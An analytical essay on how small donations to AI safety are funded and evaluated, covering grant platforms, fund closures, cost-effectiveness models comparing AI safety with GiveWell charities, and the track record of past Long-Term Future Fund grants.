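Habryka launched a new version of the S-process in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes how each evaluator submits a "funding order". For example, an evaluator might give to project Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar for Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either is only as good as a dollar for Gamma. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators and let them choose.

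When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. In Habryka's example, one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the other $50,000 alone. If their budgets for the round are equal, the first funder pays $50,000 in total and the second pays $100,000.

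This resolves the giver's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each wait for the other to pay, but only if they are honest about their interest. If the less keen funder left the project off their list, the other would pay the whole $150,000, and the first would have $50,000 more for something else. The platform can't stop a funder from understating their interest, but participants can see how the allocation changes as others adjust their lists, and a round doesn't close until every funder has approved their own grants.

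Habryka also dropped several of the old fund's rules. To be sure of being considered in one of the old fund's rounds, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a faster grant from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so a group that nobody in that network knew had little chance. Lightcone Commons has no such filter, but its evaluators don't have to look at every application, so an unknown group may depend on the star ratings that Lightcone's staff give each application when it arrives.

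Matching pledges also lose their special treatment. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software boosted applicants who agreed to take some of their grant as a match for outside donations, and about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended was in this form. Lightcone's evaluators will instead treat a match as ordinary evidence about how much good a grant would do. If other funders do the same, small donors will see fewer offers to double their gifts. They may not lose much, since many matches don't change how much a charity ends up with.

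Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000. Paying them makes it easier to recruit good people, and Habryka expects each to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started. This form of payment also means that an evaluator earns nothing by telling a funder to keep the money. Funders have to decide for themselves when an evaluator's recommendations are no longer worth following.

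Urgent projects can get money between funding rounds. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. Arrangements like this reduce the speed advantage that small donors used to have.

### What a rejection rate leaves out

Appeals for small grants often point to how many applicants receive no funding. The grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%), which is a normal rate. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications (6.4%) in a programme open to many causes. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports 15 grants from 325 proposals (4.6%) for work on holding people accountable for harmful uses of AI.

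These rates are a poor measure of how much good work lacks money. The grantmaking.ai round had a budget of $1 million. If its donor had offered $2 million and the average grant had stayed the same size, the success rate would have been about 11%, even though the applicants and their needs were the same.

Projects also apply to several funders. Lightcone Commons imported applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one project can appear in all four sets of statistics. Suppose 100 projects each apply to four funders, and each funder picks ten. Each funder rejects 90% of its applicants, but the number of projects that get money can range from ten, if the funders all pick the same ones, to 40, if they all pick different ones.

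Many applications are weak, and some good ones fail for reasons that money wouldn't fix. The grantmaking.ai round screened out 143 applications, about a quarter of the total. Astral Codex Ten says it turned down some great ideas because it lacked money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth or had conflicts of interest. A further $1,000 would help only with the first problem. The European AI & Society Fund, by contrast, describes "an abundance of strong work" among its applicants. This may well be true, but a funder would find it awkward to say otherwise.

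Sometimes a rejection doesn't reflect the evaluators' views. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted in September 2026 that it hadn't put through some applications its evaluators had recommended. It doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A small donor could support one of those groups after finding out what worried the company.

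A rejection rate can also understate the need for money, because it leaves out everyone who never applied. Some people with good ideas don't know that small grants exist, or won't give up a salary for a one in twenty chance of getting one.

A better measure would compare the best work a funder turned down with the least valuable work it paid for, which marks its funding bar. In the example with Ana and Ben, the last grant Ben made scored 5 and the best project he turned down scored 4, so an extra $100,000 would have done almost as much good as the last $100,000 did. If the best remaining project had scored 1, extra money would have been nearly useless, even if hundreds of applicants had been turned down. The grantmaking.ai figures allow a rough version of this comparison. The 58 endorsed projects that received no money made up 10% of all applications. That figure is a much better guide to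 unmet need than the 94% who were turned down, though the reviewers didn't publish how close those 58 came to the bar.

### Staff time, founders and first grants

Coefficient Giving hardly mentions money when it describes what limits it. In September 2026 it wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". It also sees a shortage among the people it funds, with "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

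The two shortages affect small donors differently. Another $1,000 won't help a lab that can't find researchers. But if a foundation lacks the time to look at small projects, some good ones may go without money, and a donor who knows about one can help fund it.

A simple calculation shows why a large foundation neglects small projects. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. For them to commit $1 billion in a year, each has to move about $23 million, or nearly $12,000 for every working hour. At that pace, they can spend about two hours on a $25,000 grant, from the first email to the final approval. The figure is crude, because some of those people do research or manage others, but it explains much of Coefficient Giving's behaviour. The foundation has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two, including the person who investigated it. In September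 it handed its grant programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact.

By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles and invited only general expressions of interest. But an organisation can be short of grantmakers and still be unable to take on many more at once, because hiring and training them takes up the time of existing ones.

Coefficient Giving is also trying to increase the number of new organisations. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety groups and offers them $200,000 to $2 million to start, with far larger sums later.

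EA Funds agrees that founders are scarce, but argues that small grants can produce more of them. People with secure jobs may not want to spend months raising money for an idea that might fail, but more of them will try if they can quickly get $25,000 to test it. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund for this reason. It also expects open applications to bring in projects that no grantmaker would have thought to ask for.

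The argument is plausible, but other funders now make grants of this size. BlueDot's seed grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 and take about four weeks. The Falcon Fund, which a regrantor runs on Manifund, mostly gives $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. The Transformative AI Fund says it responds in six to eight weeks, and in the autumn it warned applicants to expect longer waits. It has only one full-time employee, so it could run short of staff time before money.

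By 1 November 2026, nearly three months after the launch, none of the fund's grants were public. The reason may just be slow record-keeping, because the database had no grants from that quarter for any of EA Funds' other funds either. The fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year. Donors can check it for how much of the roughly $1 million in starting money the fund has spent and how many good applications it turned down for lack of money.

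### Why two funds for small donors closed

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to its public records. When it closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it gave in 2025. The records may be incomplete, but they suggest that the fund wasn't limited by a lack of money at the end, and that a $1,000 donation in 2025 may have mostly added to its bank balance.

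The fund's managers had other jobs and thought some of their other work was more useful. They also found it hard to make some of the grants they cared about most from inside a large charity, because grants to individuals, companies and groups close to politics took a lot of legal work. They closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought a new team should earn its own reputation. Several of them still make grants part-time. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons.

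Longview Philanthropy closed the Emerging Challenges Fund for a similar reason. It told donors who gave through Giving What We Can that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. Longview moves far more money for its wealthy clients, so work on the public fund probably took time away from much larger grants. Both funds closed because the skilled people they needed had more valuable work to do elsewhere, not because their managers thought small donations were useless.

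### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can had recommended both funds. It mostly assesses the organisations that choose charities, rather than the charities themselves, and asks whether a donor has good reason to follow those organisations' choices.

In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) describes how he and a colleague evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. They read Longview's internal guidance, its list of advisers and its reasoning for some of its grants. They checked whether Longview had a clear account of how each grant would help, considered what could go wrong, and asked whether someone else would pay. They also looked at Longview's grants outside the fund, because donations to the fund would free some of Longview's other money for those grants.

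Townsend acknowledges several limits to the evaluation. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and discussion. It had also started the fund and had been writing its publicity, a conflict of interest it reduced partway through by giving up the publicity work. Some of the grant documents left out sensitive details. The researchers saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so they had little evidence about how well Longview rejected weaker projects.

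Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund, so it split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. Its recommendation meant that the process looked sound, the grants looked plausible, and it knew of nothing clearly better. It did not measure how much good a dollar did. Still, its evaluators spent ten days on the question and saw private documents, which few small donors could have done.

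Nothing has replaced that advice yet. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in 2026 and found that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. It doesn't explain why each of the other seven wasn't. Giving What We Can aimed to have results by December. New funds are hard to evaluate because they have no grants to examine. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made some grants.

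### Options for a donor who wants vetted advice

Someone who gives $1,000 to the Risks and Resilience Fund in December 2026 can't be sure that any of it will go to AI safety. If the nuclear fund passes its evaluation, it will probably get a share. The Risks and Resilience Fund will hold the rest until the 2027 evaluations finish, and its usual quarterly grants should resume from the second quarter. If none of the evaluators is good enough, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose recipients after consulting experts. A delay of a few months may be acceptable to a donor who trusts that process, but it is a serious drawback for one who thinks the next few months matter a great deal.

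The Transformative AI Fund and the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers dangers other than AI, can both act sooner. Giving What We Can does not yet recommend either, so a donor who chooses one relies on its managers' judgement without an outside check.

Giving directly to an organisation takes more work, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations are a reasonable place to start. They show which groups persuaded experienced evaluators, but not whether those groups still need money after receiving their grants. The donor therefore has to ask what the group would do with 20% more money, how many months of reserves it has, and which vacancies it has failed to fill.

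A group of friends could also pool their money to get the kind of advice that large donors get. Twenty-five people with $2,000 each could reach the $50,000 that Lightcone Commons looks for in a funder. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, planned to put in about $200,000 of his own. Habryka suggests that a funder without a trusted evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and deciding whom to follow, or about 50 hours choosing projects directly. One member could do the reading for all 25. The platform's fees would add 5%, or $2,500 on $50,000, and the group would need to agree in advance who would make the final decision.

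## Numerical models of what a dollar achieves

Giving What We Can could tell donors whether a fund chose its grants carefully, but not how much good each dollar did. A few people have tried to work that out with numerical models. Most of these models apply the earlier expected-value formula, p × q × V, to each dollar:

value per dollar = (work done per dollar) × (fall in risk per unit of work) × (value per unit of fall in risk)

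If a year of a researcher's time costs $150,000, a $1,000 donation buys 1/150 of a year on average. The modeller then has to guess how much a year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe and decide whether to count people who haven't been born yet.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review commissioned by the charity researchers at SoGive, rates several ways of judging spending on existential risk. It calls randomised trials impossible and rates direct estimates of the reduction in risk as a "maybe". It recommends estimating intermediate outputs and checking the results against rough thresholds.

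### The price of 0.01 percentage points

In November 2021, people in effective altruism debated how much a funder should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.99%. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The person who raised the question was comfortable paying about $100 million, leaned weakly against paying $1 billion, and opposed paying much more than $10 billion.

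Other people used very different methods. One guessed that the risk over the next century was 10%, and that it would rise to 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion of its roughly $50 billion. This implies a price of about $154 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk. Another first guessed $50 million, then halved it after asking how much they would be willing to take from existing organisations in exchange for the same reduction.

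Someone else assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund did 10 to 100 times as much good as grants in global health, and worked backwards to a price of $34 million to $340 million. They warned that this was the wrong method because it starts from the answer. A deliberately conservative Open Philanthropy estimate was much higher, at $20 billion, but it was for faster responses to new diseases, not AI safety.

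Some of these figures are prices people would be willing to pay, and others are guesses at what the money would buy. The two can differ widely, just as someone might be willing to pay $100 for a medicine that costs $5. A donor needs to know what the money buys, which nobody in the debate had measured.

### From $1,000 to lives

The following sum is only an illustration. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of $1 billion, so if every dollar contributes equally, the gift lowers the risk by:

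1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 billion

The gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 0.8 lives saved, though the gift will almost certainly save nobody.

| Cost of lowering risk by 0.01 points | Fall in risk from $1,000 | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125 |
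| $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $1,250 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | $12,500 |

The charities GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, and saving that many at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion. AI safety would therefore save as many lives per dollar as those charities if the reduction cost $4 billion. It would save four times as many if the reduction cost $1 billion, and less than half as many if it cost $10 billion.

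One way to judge these prices is to apply them to the whole field, which expects about $1.85 billion in funding in 2026. At $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points, that money would lower the risk by less than 0.02 points. If the risk is 10%, this would reduce it by about one part in 540, which is a reasonable claim for a year's work by METR, Redwood, MIRI and hundreds of other groups. At $100 million per 0.01 points, the reduction would be one part in 54, which is harder to believe but not absurd.

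This check gives an average for the field, but diminishing returns could make the next dollar much less useful. If a large funder also gives less in response to a $1,000 gift, making the gift worth only $600, the middle figure falls from 0.8 lives to 0.48.

The sum leaves out future generations. Including them could make the answer far larger, but how much larger depends on the risk of extinction in later centuries. If humanity faces the same chance r of extinction every century, it can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. That is four centuries if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the world will stay very dangerous should therefore value surviving this century less than someone who thinks the danger will soon pass.

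### Research years and viewer minutes

In its models, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, measured research instead of guessing the effect on risk. Its unit is the "quality-adjusted research year", a year's work by an average machine learning scientist on making AI systems robust to deliberate attacks. The modellers count an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's time as a tenth of a scientist's hour. They also count some topics as ten or a hundred times as relevant as others.

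They estimated how much extra research several programmes would lead to:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3.3 |
| A talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 0.17 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 0.005 |

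Taken literally, the estimates imply that $1,000 spent on the social event does as much good as $170,000 spent on the scientist. The event's estimate is so high because each guest costs only about $15 and the modellers assume that attending shifts a researcher's later work very slightly towards safety. If the shift is real, it is extremely cheap, but a change that small is almost impossible to detect. A donor also couldn't get the same return by spending another $100,000 on the event, because the conference has a limited number of researchers to invite.

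The estimates also depend on when research is most useful. The modellers assume that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so a year of research now is worth about six years of research eight years from now. Someone might instead think that research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have more advanced AI to study. A year of research now would then be worth less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now. The two values differ by a factor of about 26. This matters a lot for student programmes, since an undergraduate may take eight years to finish a PhD.

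*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of its assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". A reader who ran the code couldn't find a tenfold difference in ability that the text described. The modellers present the numbers as a starting point for discussion, and they published the code so that others could find such mistakes and try their own assumptions.

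Viewing time is easier to measure. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, divided each channel's total viewing minutes by its cost, then multiplied the result by scores for the audience, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how far the evaluator agreed with it. Good channels achieved 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, before any adjustment.

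One creator replied that his TikTok videos had earned about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar, not 18. He also thought their quality score should be 1.0 instead of 0.1. Together, the corrections would improve his result by a factor of nearly 90. Viewing figures can be used to check the number of minutes, but they can't establish whether a minute of an engineering student's attention is worth ten times as much as a minute of someone else's.

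Mox, which runs a space for people working on AI safety and other projects, cited a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar when it announced a paid fellowship for 20 new video makers. That figure is an average for existing channels, some of which took years to find an audience, so beginners could easily do much worse. Viewing time is also only useful if it leads viewers to do something.

### How much a whole country should spend

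In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a much larger decision than whether to make a small donation. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

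Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which the United States has ten years to reduce. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. AI safety organisations expect less than a hundredth of that in 2026.

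Jones's main example appears to have an arithmetic problem, at least in the March 2025 version. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. By Jones's calculation this lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. He seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If he counted ten years of costs, the best amount to spend in this example would be zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, some spending would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.4%, and Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

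Even a sound argument for spending more in total wouldn't show what a donor's $1,000 achieves. Jones assumes a figure for how well the money works. In his example, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, so each 0.01 points costs about $1.2 trillion. That is over a thousand times the middle price in the worked sum. If his figure is right, $1,000 saves about 0.0006 expected lives worldwide, at roughly $1.5 million each. A rich country might pay that, since it already pays up to $10 million to save one of its own citizens. But a donor could save about 300 times as many people by giving the same money to GiveWell's charities.

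*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". The two economists ask how much consumption people should be willing to give up each year for certainty that AI will go well, which no charity can offer. In one scenario, where the danger grows as people get richer, they should be willing to give up almost all of it.

A more recent model addresses a donor's question more directly by valuing one additional researcher. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that an extra early-career researcher does about as much good each year as a few million dollars given to GiveWell's charities. If the true figure is $3 million and funding the position costs $150,000 a year, a dollar spent on it does 20 times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell. That is equivalent to paying $200 million per 0.01 points, well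 within the range of the 2021 guesses. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because people in the same movement made both sets of guesses. The author considers the inputs very conservative, but endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

### When the middle number is a guess

The strongest reason to distrust all of these results is that nobody knows how much a year of safety work lowers the risk. The 2021 guesses about what funders should pay ranged from $25 million to $1 billion, even though the people who made them had similar views and had read many of the same things.

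Modellers can reply that a donor has to choose anyway. Someone who counts only people alive today, goes by expected lives saved, and gives to GiveWell instead of AI safety is acting as if reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points costs more than $4 billion. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't make a high estimate trustworthy. The highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high, because errors helped put it at the top. The estimate for the $5,200 social event may well be an example. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an earlier model of what one researcher achieves, argued that cost-effectiveness is hard to estimate even in global health, where charities get much clearer feedback, and was therefore far more sceptical of AI safety models that produce enormous expected values.

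One crude way to allow for this is to divide the estimate by ten. At $1 billion per 0.01 points, AI safety then goes from four times as good as GiveWell's charities to less than half as good. At $100 million, it goes from 40 times as good to four times. A donor who trusts the lower figure can therefore be very sceptical of the model and still give to AI safety, but one who thinks $1 billion is about right would need to be fairly confident in the model.

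More careful work could narrow the range a little. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* is a roughly 20-hour attempt to rate marginal donations to nonprofits, and its author expected to write quite different things after 100 hours. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* offers a more systematic method, but its automated researchers didn't contact the applicants.

Few people publish this kind of analysis. In comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Chen wrote in April 2026 that Manifund had no more cost-effectiveness studies planned after the one on video makers. He thought that criticising people in such a close-knit field took thick skin, and that large funders had little to gain from publishing their own analyses.

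### Work that makes things worse

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that safety work does harm. A method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the profits can pay for more powerful models. A campaign can also turn politicians against the regulation it promotes.

Suppose a piece of work has probability b of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected benefit is then multiplied by (1 − 2b). The 0.8 lives in the worked sum become 0.64 if b is 10%, 0.4 if it is 25%, and zero if it is 50%. Above 50%, the expected benefit is negative, and the donor would do better to keep the money. Higher stakes would not make such a gift worthwhile, because they increase the harm as well.

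Modellers can include the possibility that funded work does harm, although many don't. Abramovitch and Chen score a video's message from −1 to 1, so a popular video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would count against its maker. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) allows for safety research that also makes AI more capable.

Gan models how an AI company divides its computing power between improving its AI, doing safety research and serving customers. In one version, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they are not evidence that donations could achieve anything similar. The more useful result for a donor is that, in the cases Gan tested, committing to a fixed amount of safety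 research before knowing how well it works has little downside, unless the research also speeds up AI.

Even speeding up AI doesn't have an obvious effect on risk. Gan distinguishes between the danger added by each month an advanced system is in use and the danger added by each increase in its abilities. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period, so the monthly danger adds up to less, but it also leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. Jones mentions other economists who think it may be best to get through the dangerous period quickly.

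Donors can choose work with a lower b even though they can't settle that debate. A group that tests finished models for dangerous behaviour probably does less to speed up AI than one that develops better training methods.

### A 1 in 10 billion chance

If $1 billion reduces extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, a donor with $1,000 can have either about a 1 in 5 chance of saving one person through GiveWell's charities or a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone through AI safety work. On average, the AI safety gift saves 0.8 lives and the GiveWell gift saves 0.2. Many people would still choose the 1 in 5 chance, and some philosophers think it is a mistake to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do, however much is at stake.

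Defenders of the calculation reply that the probability is tiny only because the gift is small. If a million people each gave $1,000, together they would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. But if each of them ignored any chance as small as 1 in 10 billion, none would give. Governments often pay to reduce risks of around 1 in 10,000, for example with crash barriers and limits on pollution. Jones similarly thinks the danger itself justifies large spending even if its probability is only 1%.

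This is a good answer to someone who objects only to the size of the number, but it doesn't help if the number is unreliable. Engineers can count crashes on roads with and without barriers, whereas the 1 in 10,000 here is a guess.

In *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that caution about risk could favour hastening human extinction. A long future might contain enormous happiness or enormous suffering, and someone who adds up both but gives extra weight to the worst possibilities might conclude that they should pay to bring extinction sooner. Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't averse to risk, because their choice affects others who are. A commenter on the paper accepted the conclusion for risk-averse utilitarians but not for other utilitarians, arguing that a utilitarian has no basic reason to care about other people's attitudes to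 risk. The argument doesn't affect the figure of 0.8 lives in the worked sum, which counts only people alive today and so doesn't depend on whether the distant future will be good.

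## Grant histories: what small sums have paid for

Grant records show what earlier donations paid for and how often nobody could find a result. They don't show how much a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI, so that figure in the models is still a guess.

The Long-Term Future Fund has the longest record of small grants. It closed in August 2026 because its managers had other work they thought more useful. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $43,000, so a $1,000 donation covered about 2.3% of one.

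A single donor could almost have covered some of the smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) lists $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent computing power for a paper introducing a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report that the fund paid Daniel Filan $23,544 to make 12 episodes of a podcast in which he interviews AI safety researchers. At that rate, $1,000 pays for about half an episode.

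### How often the grants worked

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had become of 23 grants, worth $803,650, about two years after the fund made them. The last column shows where a $1,000 donation would have gone if the fund had divided it in the same proportions:

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $222 |
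| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $183 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $100 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $137 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $358 |

About $400 of the $1,000 went to projects that did at least as well as expected. If every project that Sempere couldn't judge was also a success, the figure rises to about $760. He was disappointed at first, but thought the result might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big wins. EA Funds similarly warns donors that most grants from the fund's successor will return little or nothing.

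These verdicts are rough. Sempere mostly searched the web for each grantee and contacted few people. At first he was inclined to count a grantee as a failure if he found no results, but when he followed up with some of these grantees, he learned they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. The rating "as successful as expected" depends on what he expected of each project, so a modest project that met his expectations ranks above an ambitious one that fell slightly short.

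Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the grantee. The two he published were both successes. He had good reasons for choosing them, since one grantee was a public figure and he asked the other for permission. But a reader who saw only those two would think much better of the fund than one who saw the table.

Few people have repeated the exercise. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants*, a critique of the Long-Term Future Fund's choices, suggested that funders spend about 2% of their money on outside evaluation. That would have been about $700,000 over the fund's lifetime.

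### What became of particular grants

One of Sempere's two published examples is Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, so $1,000 would have bought roughly 14,000 views. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserves only part of the credit. Sempere couldn't tell whether the views had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor, though a commenter on *Review of Past Grants* knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos.

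The other example is Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who received $50,000 for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. This is an unusually clear claim about what would have happened without the money, but it comes from the recipient.

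The best-known success is MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when it was an eight-week course. By 2025 MATS was large enough to rent a conference campus in Berkeley for five months for about $1.2 million, according to the campus's owner, Lightcone Infrastructure. The grant was about 2.6% of the $12.16 million the fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. MATS later attracted gifts of up to $11.8 million, so it might have found the $316,000 elsewhere in 2022.

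Small grants can also help a funder decide whom to back. The fund gave Alexander Turner, who studied when AI systems would seek power, $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved another $220,000 to support him for a year. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grants, wasn't excited by Turner's research directions but thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years. Turner had found more in those directions than Habryka expected, so Habryka wanted to fund more of the work.

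Sometimes a grant's most useful result is unplanned. In February 2022 the fund gave three people $200,000 to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang recommended the grant mainly as an investment in the team. By June 2023 he was less sure of the grant's value, because money had become much scarcer. But that year one of the three, Austin Chen, founded Manifund, where donors have since given millions of dollars to AI safety projects. Manifold still relies partly on philanthropy, and said in November 2026 that funders had agreed to give it another $275,000.

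The fund's most criticised grant was $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make a video game explaining the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. *Review of Past Grants* found no trace of the game almost two years later. The fund manager who had recommended the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He also pointed out that most start-ups produce little, and that $100,000 pays a good software engineer for only two to five months. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

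Even a finished game would have been hard to judge. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, drew 450,000 players in 11 days, but two of the fund's managers disagreed about whether it had achieved anything. One knew of nobody it had convinced to work on AI safety. The other knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

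### The projects an extra $1,000 paid for

MATS is weaker evidence of the value of a $1,000 donation than it seems. If the fund had received $1,000 less in 2022, it would almost certainly still have funded MATS. It would have given less to the accepted project its managers liked least. Borderline projects like that one are better evidence of what a donor's own $1,000 did.

In November 2023, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) gave donors fictional versions of the most promising applications the fund's managers were turning down for lack of money, each based on one to three real applications. A similar list from late 2024 included a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent research. The fund told readers that extra donations would pay for projects of about that quality or slightly worse.

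How much worse borderline projects are than the average depends on how well grantmakers can predict success. If they could predict it perfectly, a project as successful as MATS would never be a borderline case. They clearly can't, since Lone Pine Games got $100,000 and Turner did better than Habryka expected. But they can predict it to some extent, because Sempere found that people who had already done similar work did much better with their grants, and evaluators can see past work in an application. A borderline grant is therefore probably worth less than the average one, but still has some chance of being a big success.

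Grantees are more likely to find other money now than they once were. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several now run large programmes for small projects and career changes. If an applicant has a 70% chance of getting the same money elsewhere, there is only a 30% chance that the project depends on the grant. Otherwise, the grant's value lies in what the other funder does with the money it saves. A good result from a $30,000 grant in 2019 is therefore better evidence for small grants than the same result in 2026.

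In some cases, though, it is easy to see what the recipient would have done without the grant. One student told the fund that his grant let him spend time on research and coursework instead of part-time jobs. He produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished his degree early enough that he didn't need the whole grant. He might have achieved some of this while working part-time, but he would have had fewer hours for it.

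### Small grants made in 2026

Small grants are now much more common. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Most of the projects are too new to have results. BlueDot also runs a five-day incubator for people starting new organisations, and reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders. This suggests that those funders liked the projects, but not that the projects have achieved anything yet.

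Donors can avoid paying for work that never appears by paying after it is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, gave $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round and has also awarded $75,000 in prizes for completed research. A prize can't have caused the work it rewards unless the researcher was hoping for one, but it may still help fund the researcher's next project or encourage others who expect more prizes.

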